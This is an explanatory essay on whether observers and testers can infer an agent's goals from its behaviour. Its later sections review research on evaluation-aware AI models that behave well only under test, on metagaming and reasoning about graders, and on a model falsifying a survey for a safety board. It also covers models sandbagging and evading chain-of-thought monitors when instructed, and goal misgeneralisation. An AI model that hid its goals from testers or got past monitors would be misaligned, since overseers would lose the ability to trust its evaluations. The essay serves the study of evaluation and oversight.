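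Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. A medical system that did well whatever happened to its patients' blood pressure would need a model of how blood pressure affects each treatment. But the observer would have to watch the system after such changes to find out that it adapts this well, and in the medical example the observer has only seen it before them.

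## Are some agents unpredictable however long they are watched?

In the medical example, the observer couldn't predict the system's choices because the system's past behaviour didn't show what it believed about the new patients. But an observer who knew all of an agent's beliefs and could read its program could still fail to predict its choices, because some agents can respond to the prediction itself and some programs are too hard to analyse.

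### Agents that read the prediction

Suppose a screen at the entrance to the airport hall shows which way each passenger will turn. One contrary passenger always reads the screen and turns the other way, so every prediction about this passenger is false. Watching another thousand trips won't help, even if the observer already knows exactly how the passenger decides. A passenger who takes detours to conceal a gate can take only a limited number of extra steps, but the contrary passenger can falsify the screen's prediction on every trip.

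Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that does the same with two lights. It flashes red when it receives the prediction "green", and green when it receives "red". Anyone could build it, and nothing about it is random. A faster computer would not help the predictor, because what the box does depends on the prediction it receives. The predictor would have to know its own prediction before working it out. Ismael traces the puzzle to a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven and to earlier work by Karl Popper.

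Predicting a probability instead of an action doesn't help either. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a hypothetical rebel called Bob, who refuses to do something if he is shown a prediction that gives it a probability of 50 per cent or more, and does it otherwise. If the prediction is 50 per cent, Bob certainly won't do it, so the prediction is wrong by 50 percentage points, and any other prediction would be wrong by more.

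Bob's unpredictability depends on the sudden jump in his behaviour at 50 per cent. Suppose a milder rebel turns right with probability 1 − q when the screen predicts a right turn with probability q. The screen is then correct if it shows 50 per cent. More generally, if an agent's response changes gradually with the number on the screen, at least one number will be correct. An agent can therefore be influenced by predictions and still be predictable.

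The argument about Bob combines three assumptions that can't all be true: that some method predicts every process accurately, that some process always does the opposite of the prediction it receives, and that someone can connect the two. Ismael's box shows that the contrary process is easy to build, and connecting it to a predictor takes only a wire, so the first assumption is the one to give up.

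There is no contradiction without the connection. In the example, the machine that predicts Bob is right 99 per cent of the time as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The airport's observer could likewise keep the prediction in a sealed envelope. A bystander who knows the contrary passenger's habit could even use the screen to predict the turn, expecting a left when it shows "right".

Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, concludes that the puzzle shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. That is fair for the screen and the box, but keeping a prediction secret doesn't always stop the agent from defying it. Scriven considered a device that has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of the result. It doesn't need access to the prediction, but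 it must finish the calculation before it acts.

### Will this program ever turn right?

A computer program can do what Scriven's device does, because it can contain a copy of another program. Suppose someone claims to have written a perfect checker, which reads any program's code and correctly answers whether that program will ever turn right. A programmer could write a program called Contrary, which runs the checker on Contrary's own code, then stops without turning if the answer is "yes" and turns right if it is "never". The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

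Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general theorem in 1953. It covers every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. No checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. If having a goal is a matter of how a program behaves, always heading for Gate 2 is one of these properties.

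An agent's behaviour can be hard to predict even if its program is short. A robot could be programmed to walk straight ahead while testing the even numbers one by one, starting from 4, and to turn right if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and nobody has proved or refuted this. An observer could therefore read the robot's entire program and still not know whether it will ever turn right. Someone who watched for long enough would see the turn if it happened, but no amount of watching could show that the robot will never turn.

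Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that always gives the correct answer for every program. Some programs are still easy to predict, such as one that consists of the instructions "walk four steps, then stop", which will never turn right. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" could also be right every time it says "yes" or "never".

The theorem also doesn't prevent an observer from finding out what a program will do within a fixed time. To learn whether a program will turn right in its first million steps, the observer can run a copy for that many steps. Contrary can't defeat this check, because running the check on itself would take it more than a million steps.

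Even questions about a program's entire future can be answered if it has a fixed amount of memory and receives no input. Once its memory returns to an earlier state, it must repeat itself forever. A program with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, so an observer can wait for the repetition. But 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the repetition may take too long to observe.

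Engineers can avoid the problem by building a program so that they can prove what it does. For example, they could put any program inside a filter that replaces every command to turn right with a command to stop. The robot will then never turn right, and nobody has to analyse the program inside. This works because a filter can easily recognise a command to turn right. It would be much harder to write one that blocks every command that will eventually make somebody miss a flight.

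### When rational players can learn to predict each other

An agent that can guess what an observer expects can respond to the prediction without reading it. Game theorists study this with repeated games such as matching pennies. Every day, players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ.

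In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. The only equilibrium here is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Predicting a player means getting the probabilities right, so a forecast of 50 per cent heads perfectly predicts someone who tosses a fair coin.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) show in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players who update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule eventually predict future play accurately, provided each initially gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. If they also choose best responses to their beliefs, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. They may still be wrong about what an opponent would do in situations that never arise.

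The condition is hard to meet, because no belief can prepare a player for every possible opponent. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that for any method of prediction there is an opponent who always does whatever the method rates as less likely. This opponent doesn't need to see the predictions, because their strategy is a fixed response to each possible history of the game. But a different method could predict the same opponent perfectly, and this is true of any agent with a fixed, non-random strategy.

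Nachbar's main concern is that rational players tend to choose strategies that their opponents don't expect. Suppose A and B each believe that the other is using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin every day. Each would quickly learn to predict an opponent who used any of these. But none of the three is a best response to such a belief, because a player who expects to learn about an opponent should adapt to what they learn. One best response for A is to see what B plays on the first day and play the same from then on. B can play the opposite of A's first choice from the second day on.

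Suppose both play heads on the first day. From the second day, A plays heads every day and B plays tails. A has seen B play heads and then tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so A concludes that B is tossing a coin. A then loses every day and attributes this to bad luck, because A's initial beliefs allow no other explanation. B predicts A correctly, but only because A happens to behave like someone who always plays heads. Whatever they play on the first day, one of them ends up in A's position.

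Adding strategies to the list the players consider doesn't solve the problem, because the best response becomes more complicated too. Nachbar (1997) proved that in many repeated games, each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not use. The proof requires the players' beliefs to be diverse, which roughly means that the list must treat both players alike, must not depend on the payoffs, and must include simple variations of any strategy already on it.

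Nachbar claims only that being open-minded doesn't guarantee successful prediction. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the strategies on such a list that would be optimal. He shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where the players gain by doing the same thing.

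### A game in which learning fails

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, prove a stronger result that holds whatever the players initially believe and however they learn. They change the prizes in matching pennies. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A buys B a coke, and if A plays tails and B plays heads, a bag of chips. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. Their tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range of values, once, before the first day.

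The main idea of the proof is easiest to see with players who care only about today's prize. A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to that player. Suppose every prize is worth 1 to the player who receives it and −1 to the other player, except that B values the coke at 1.1. Heads and tails are then equally good for B only if B expects A to play heads with a probability of exactly 20/41 (about 0.488). B plays heads for certain if its forecast is 0.48 and tails for certain if it is 0.49.

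B's forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and what both players have done so far. After ten days there are about a million possible histories, so there are at most about a million possible forecasts. B's tastes come from a continuous range, so the probability that they produce an exact tie with any of these forecasts is zero. The same is true on every other day, and for A.

With probability one, then, each player chooses heads or tails every day without randomising. If both forecast well, each would be nearly sure of the other's choice. A would then match B's choice, and B would choose the opposite of A's, which is impossible. So every day, at least one of them must forecast badly.

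Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might give up a prize today to influence what the other does tomorrow. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well for long enough, neither could expect to gain much from the rest of the game. Any predictable choice would give the opponent a chance to gain more, so both would have to choose at random for many days in a row. This again requires an exact tie, which has probability zero. The general theorem covers games whose payoffs differ from those of a game like matching pennies by small random amounts. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts never shrinks to zero.

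The proof assumes that players respond to even the tiniest difference in value. If B chose more or less at random whenever heads and tails were worth nearly the same, as real people might, the argument about exact ties would fail.

The result is also limited to the players and does not cover everyone who watches them. Foster and Young note that an outsider may see regular averages. If each player expects the other to play heads as often as in the past, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach those of the equilibrium. In the version where players care only about the current round, an outsider who knew both players' preferences and forecasting methods could predict every move, because neither player ever chooses at random.

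### Knowing the result but not the moves

In the game with ice cream and coke, both players know that the other wants the prizes, but they can't predict from this what the other will do next. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's moves either, but can be fairly sure of losing. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopaedia entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, names this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable outcome after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge found that he couldn't write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself.

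Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they knew it would try to win, because they had written the rule it used to choose them.

The entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer estimates the probability that Deep Blue will choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests it has found something the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

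The observer can therefore be confident that Deep Blue will win because they know its goal and ability, without predicting each move. An observer with unlimited computing power wouldn't need this shortcut, because they could calculate the whole game. The shortcut works only when one player is stronger, since knowing that two equally strong players both want to win doesn't show who will.

An observer can also reason from results to goals. If one short description fits the results of all an agent's past actions, it may describe the agent's goal, and the observer can expect future results to fit it too. Someone who doesn't understand any of Deep Blue's moves could watch it win fifty games and conclude that it is trying to win. As with the mouse and the cheese, more specific goals such as "win within 80 moves" may fit the same fifty games.

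An agent's methods are sometimes easier to recognise than its final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding an alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could work out that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

How predictable an agent is also depends on where it can act. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, even the most intelligent player can't surprise an opponent with a better move, because people already know the best ones.

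Knowing an agent's goal therefore helps an observer predict the result much more than it helps them rule out a particular action along the way. A passenger who knows the airport better than the observer may be almost certain to reach Gate 2, but may get there through a staff corridor that the observer didn't know existed.

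## Can tests show which goals an AI system has?

A developer about to release an AI system is in much the same position as the observer in the airport hall. The developer gives the system tasks, records what it does, and tries to work out which goals it will pursue once people start using it. In the hall, worst case distinctiveness (WCD) guarantees that at most one gate remains possible after a known number of steps. Keren and colleagues didn't write about language models, so we have to infer from their definitions whether testers could have a similar guarantee.

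### What the guarantee would need

The guarantee holds only if the list of candidate goals is complete. A tester might list "do what users ask", "get high scores" and "gain computing power", but nobody knows what else training could have produced. Each goal also has variants, such as "do what users ask only when someone is checking". If the system's real goal isn't on the list, the tester may end up sure of a wrong answer.

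Testers would also need a model of the setting, because WCD is a maximum over every plan the agent could follow. A system that can run programs and use the internet has more possible actions than anyone can list, and some may be unfamiliar to the testers, as the staff corridor was to the airport's observer. The relevant plans also continue after the test and may involve users and tools that don't exist yet.

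Finally, testers have to know how much the agent will do that doesn't serve its goal. In the hall, WCD rises by two for every two extra steps passengers are willing to walk. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for an AI system. If WCD is longer than the test, the test can end before the agent has to reveal its goal.

A warehouse robot with a fixed map and six possible destinations might meet all these conditions, but a general-purpose AI system in public use meets none of them.

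### Goals that begin the same way

Some actions help with almost any large goal. Getting money, gaining computing power and staying in operation are useful both for curing a disease and for winning an election. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Seeing an AI system take such actions therefore reveals little about which goal it has.

Systems with different goals can behave the same way in training. A system whose goal is to help users has a reason to do its tasks well, but a system with another goal may also have a reason to do them well, because developers change or discard systems that do badly. Both give good answers, so developers can't tell from the answers which system they have.

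This argument applies only to systems that plan for goals that extend beyond the test. A system whose only goal is to finish its present task gains nothing from more computing power next year. A system can also be good at something without having it as a goal. For example, a program might trade shares successfully without any plan to become rich.

A system that plans ahead may lose little by hiding its goal. Suppose it can either pursue a hidden goal at once, or behave well during a test of 100 steps and pursue the goal afterwards. Waiting multiplies the value of everything it later achieves by γ¹⁰⁰, where γ is its discount factor. If γ is 0.9, waiting removes almost all of that value, so the system acts at once and the test reveals the goal. If γ is 0.9999, waiting reduces the value by only about 1 per cent. If testers would shut down any system that showed such a goal, a system with the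 higher γ does better by behaving well until the test is over.

### Hypotheses that a test cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem. He starts with an "evaluation regime", which is a fixed testing procedure. It determines a finite set of exchanges, H_E, that the evaluator could possibly record. A hypothesis θ describes how the system would behave in every exchange, whether or not it belongs to H_E. It does so through a policy

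π_θ(a | h, z)

This is the probability that the system takes action a after the exchange h, given any other information z it has. For example, z might be a phrase in its instructions that appears only in tests.

A system is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a signal that carries some information about whether it is being tested. This definition covers both a system that deliberately deceives its testers and one that has merely come to rely on a feature that all the tests share, and the two can behave identically in every test.

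Two hypotheses are indistinguishable if they give the same probability to every record the test could produce. Santos-Grueiro calls the hypotheses that a test can't separate from the true one its "indistinguishability set". The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour only in the finite set H_E.
- The system's policy can depend on z.
- At least two hypotheses give the same policy throughout H_E and different policies elsewhere.

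If an AI system's replies in a test have the same probabilities under two hypotheses about its goals, its behaviour in that test cannot show which hypothesis is true. The evaluator follows the same procedure in either case, so any record of what the evaluator sends and how the system replies is equally likely under both hypotheses, however many times the test is repeated.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a 10-by-10 grid, where a bridge leads past deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. In later use, the guardrails are there only half the time, but the lava is just as dangerous. One agent always avoids the lava. Another aims to take as few steps as possible. It keeps to the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava.

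| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 simulated runs, so the two agents failed about nine and eight times respectively in the tests. An evaluator who relied on these results would have no reason to prefer the safe agent.

A third agent needs the guardrails to find its way and fails without them, although taking a shortcut is not its goal. An evaluator who saw an agent fall into the lava would know something was wrong, but not whether the agent lacked an ability or had a different goal.

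Santos-Grueiro also shows that a current language model can follow a policy of complying fully when there is an explicit sign of testing and behaving differently when there is none. This establishes that such policies are possible, but not that they arise in ordinary training.

The theorem's third assumption already states that the two hypotheses agree on everything the test can show. This assumption alone is enough for the conclusion, whether or not there is any signal that a test is going on. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility.

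The theorem places the testing of AI systems among the identification problems that Koopmans described, where more data of the same kind don't help. Bellot and colleagues' bounds also rule out little when the conditions of use were rare in testing, and they get even weaker if the system pursues a proxy goal.

Evaluation awareness matters because it confines a system's misbehaviour to untested situations. If a system misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations and testers draw 500 tests at random from real use, they have a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave. But if it misbehaves only when there are no guardrails, and every test has guardrails, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

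The preprint also gives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Let I be the amount of information that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in. The unit is the nat, and certainty corresponds to about 0.69 nats if both are equally likely beforehand. Let V be the largest difference between the probability of any type of action in tests and its probability in use. Then

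V ≤ √(2I)

In the lava example, if the guardrails are the only clue, I is about 0.22 and V can't exceed 0.66. A direct count gives a tighter limit of 0.5, because the guardrails are missing only half the time. The failure rate of the agent that takes shortcuts rises by 0.48, close to this limit.

If testers could remove every clue that distinguishes tests from real use, the system would have to behave the same way in both. But even a rare clue can matter. Suppose one appears in 2 per cent of real cases and never in tests. It carries only about 1 per cent of the information needed to tell the two apart with certainty, yet a system could respond to it with an action that no tester has ever seen.

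### How well AI systems recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need or to be measuring the model's performance. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

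Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found AUROCs of up to 0.83 on an earlier collection of records, and up to 0.95 on the records in which the model acted as an agent.

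These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, which assumes that it answers honestly. They also found that all the models rated records written by Claude models as more like real use, and that the writer's identity accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The records of real use came from public collections, in which the requests may differ from those of a company's own users.

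*Evaluation awareness* can also show in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity differed between test and real prompts in all six models studied.

Researchers check whether a model recognises, unprompted, that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published such measurements for OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, revisits these measurements and compares versions of o3 from a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The researchers gave each version alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

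Over this stage, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, so o3 was not describing every task as an alignment test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that these remarks affected how often o3 misbehaved.

They also studied a broader habit they call "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming became more common in both kinds of test. They suspect that training favours it because it helps a model score well on many tasks. If so, it is another behaviour that systems with different goals share.

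One experiment shows that the model's habit of remarking on the evaluation depends on incentives. These remarks became much more common during training when the researchers told the model that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release, but there was no such increase when they said a low score would.

More awareness of oversight didn't always lead to better behaviour. In another test, the model filled in a private survey and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse it upgrades if its answers seemed too power-seeking. As training went on, the model wrote more about possible oversight, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start.

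*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5, a later model, reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48 per cent of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 per cent. Samples with such awareness contained fewer covert actions overall, but Apollo Research attributes this to differences between the tests. For example, a test that looks artificial might also offer little incentive to act covertly. Apollo Research says it can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than elsewhere.

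According to the trade news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, showed awareness of alignment tests in its written output in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI cautions against reading the drop as good news. A model may notice a test without writing that it has.

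Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran into the same difficulty with o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between late capability training and release, and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about the grading.

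### What passing and failing show

None of this makes tests useless, as Santos-Grueiro says himself. He also denies that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research still regards tests of outward behaviour as a valuable first assessment, but says that evaluation awareness increasingly affects them.

Tests can disprove that an agent always behaves a certain way, but they can't prove it. A single fall into lava shows that an agent doesn't always avoid lava, while a thousand safe crossings don't establish that it always will. Similarly, *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that if a system repeatedly causes harm, no claim about its inner character can excuse it. Disproving a claim about an agent's goals also requires assuming that it didn't fall into the lava by mistake. But a developer deciding only whether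 to release the agent can reject it either way.

Tests that resemble real use rule out more hypotheses about an agent's goals. In the lava example, an evaluator who removed the guardrails from a single layout would catch the agent that takes shortcuts about 97 per cent of the time, but it is hard to know which feature to remove.

OpenAI tries to avoid this difficulty by building tests from real conversations. According to the system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), the model's safety report, researchers take the beginnings of conversations that people had with GPT-5.5, let the new model continue them, and count how often it misbehaves. To check the method, they used it to estimate how often GPT-5.5 misbehaved in ordinary chats and compared the estimates with the actual rates. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

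Coding tasks are harder to reproduce, because the model's actions change files and other systems. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the results of those actions. A judge model was given a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The coding simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. This is good evidence that realistic tests can predict behaviour, at least misbehaviour that a model doesn't hide.

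Even tests built from real conversations contain some clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with new ones from the model they were testing, but the style of the original writer still affected whether models took the conversation for a test. Old conversations also can't include tasks that people would bring only to a more capable system.

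Hiding a goal is difficult and can interfere with pursuing it. A system that is unsure whether it is being tested can pursue its goal and risk exposure, or behave well and perhaps miss a real opportunity. If it treats every doubtful case as a test, it will also behave well in much of its real use. A system that plans in its chain of thought must also hide those plans from anyone who reads it.

To measure how well its models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI gave them instructions such as to avoid certain words while reasoning. With chains of about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, up from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5.

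OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. Because Astra was following instructions, these experiments do not show what it would choose to do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

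### How much a pass should change the odds

In a follow-up preprint, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro accepts that good behaviour in tests is probabilistic evidence of good behaviour in use if the system follows much the same policy in both. Otherwise he considers the evidence fundamentally ambiguous. But a tester who doesn't know whether a system would recognise a test can still learn something from the result.

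Suppose the tester initially gives a 10 per cent probability to the system having a harmful goal. A harmless system passes every test, while a harmful one passes only if it manages to hide its goal. If a harmful system has a 90 per cent chance of passing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system which has passed is harmful:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.091

The table gives the same probability for other chances of passing, after one test and after twenty.

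| Chance that a harmful system passes a test | Probability of harm after one pass | After 20 independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.00001% |

The tests are worthless only if the system never slips, as in the theorem. But the tester has to estimate the chance of passing as well as the initial 10 per cent. Measurements of evaluation awareness don't give the chance of passing, because a system that recognises a test may still misbehave in it.

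A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and that harmful systems fail 10 per cent of tests while harmless ones fail 1 per cent by mistake. One failure then raises the probability that the system is harmful to about 53 per cent, while one pass lowers it only to about 9 per cent.

The figures for 20 passes assume that a harmful system has an independent chance of failing each test. If all the tests contain the same clue, a system that recognises it once may recognise it every time. If it does, the probability that the system is harmful stays at 9.1 per cent in the 90 per cent case, however many of these tests it passes.

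## What have studies of real AI systems found?

A clue shared by all the training examples can change which goal a system learns, just as a clue shared by all the tests can mislead testers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the effect on learning with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score.

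In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent whose goal was to get the coin would have earned the same points in every training level as one whose goal was to reach the end. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. If an agent in a game kept running into enemies, it would show a lack of ability, and an observer could infer little about its goal.

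An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so counting coins can mislead an observer about whether the agent wants them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random places, this agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept running right when it missed the coin, and the paper suggests that it may only have been better than the baseline at avoiding monsters and lava.

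### Moving right, or moving to the wall?

The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been beside it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This rules out the wall as the goal, so "move right" is the best remaining description.

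The agent had learned with the help of a critic, a part of the system that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a coin's presence there made no noticeable difference. An observer who treated these estimates as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall. Evidence from inside a system can therefore point to the wrong goal if the observer looks at the wrong part.

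In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines.

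A third agent earned points for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key made sense. When keys became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

In CoinRun, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with cheese near one corner, it kept relying on the cheese's position until they let the cheese appear in quite a large area.

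Moving the coin worked like moving the friend to Gate 1. It ruled out the coin as the goal, and the test with a permeable wall ruled out the wall. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might also explain their agents' behaviour. They knew in advance which object to move because they had created the ambiguity themselves.

### How much does a goal help to predict behaviour?

MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how strongly an agent's behaviour supports a particular goal. It compares two predictions of what the agent will do. One assumes that the agent pursues a certain reward function with some degree of skill, and the other assumes that it picks actions at random.

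For an agent that chooses among n actions at each step, the measure is

MEG = the maximum over β of the expected sum of [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

Here π_β(a|s) is the probability that an agent with the supposed reward function takes action a in state s. The number β sets how strongly the rewards influence its choices. The observer uses whichever β best fits the agent's behaviour, so an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly can still count as having one. The sum is over all the agent's choices, and the expectation is over its actual behaviour.

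In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction under the cheese hypothesis also says 80 per cent. Its average log probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives log 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. If the mouse always ran to the cheese, its MEG would be 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two actions. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative. The score alone doesn't show whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

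If the observer doesn't know which reward function to try, a program can search for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. They calculated the best policy for a goal that covered one square, then for goals that covered up to four squares.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward function | MEG for the best one found |
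|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal covers more squares, more policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal. The true reward function therefore scores lower. The best reward function found still scores high because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the goal, and a reward for only those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward function does.

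With a goal of four squares, an observer who picked the reward function with the highest score would therefore have picked the wrong one, even though it predicted the agent's behaviour very well. If somebody blocked the nearest squares, an agent that replanned for the true reward would go to another part of the goal, while an agent that wanted only the blocked squares would have no reason to.

The search can also miss the best answer. For the goal of one square, it found a reward function that scored 34.3, although the true one scored 37.8.

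MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. The observer must be able to try out policies in the agent's environment, and the calculation may be too slow for large environments. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks of measuring. If an agent never randomises, a reward for doing exactly what it does will always get the maximum score, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy passenger. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes.

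The score covers only the conditions in which the agent acted. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would have had the same MEG. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves lead the agent to different places.

### What happens if the outcome is already guaranteed?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to choose which condition to change. They define intention by what the agent would do if it could get the outcome anyway. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action, once guaranteed to cause the same outcome, would be just as good for it.

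In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would.

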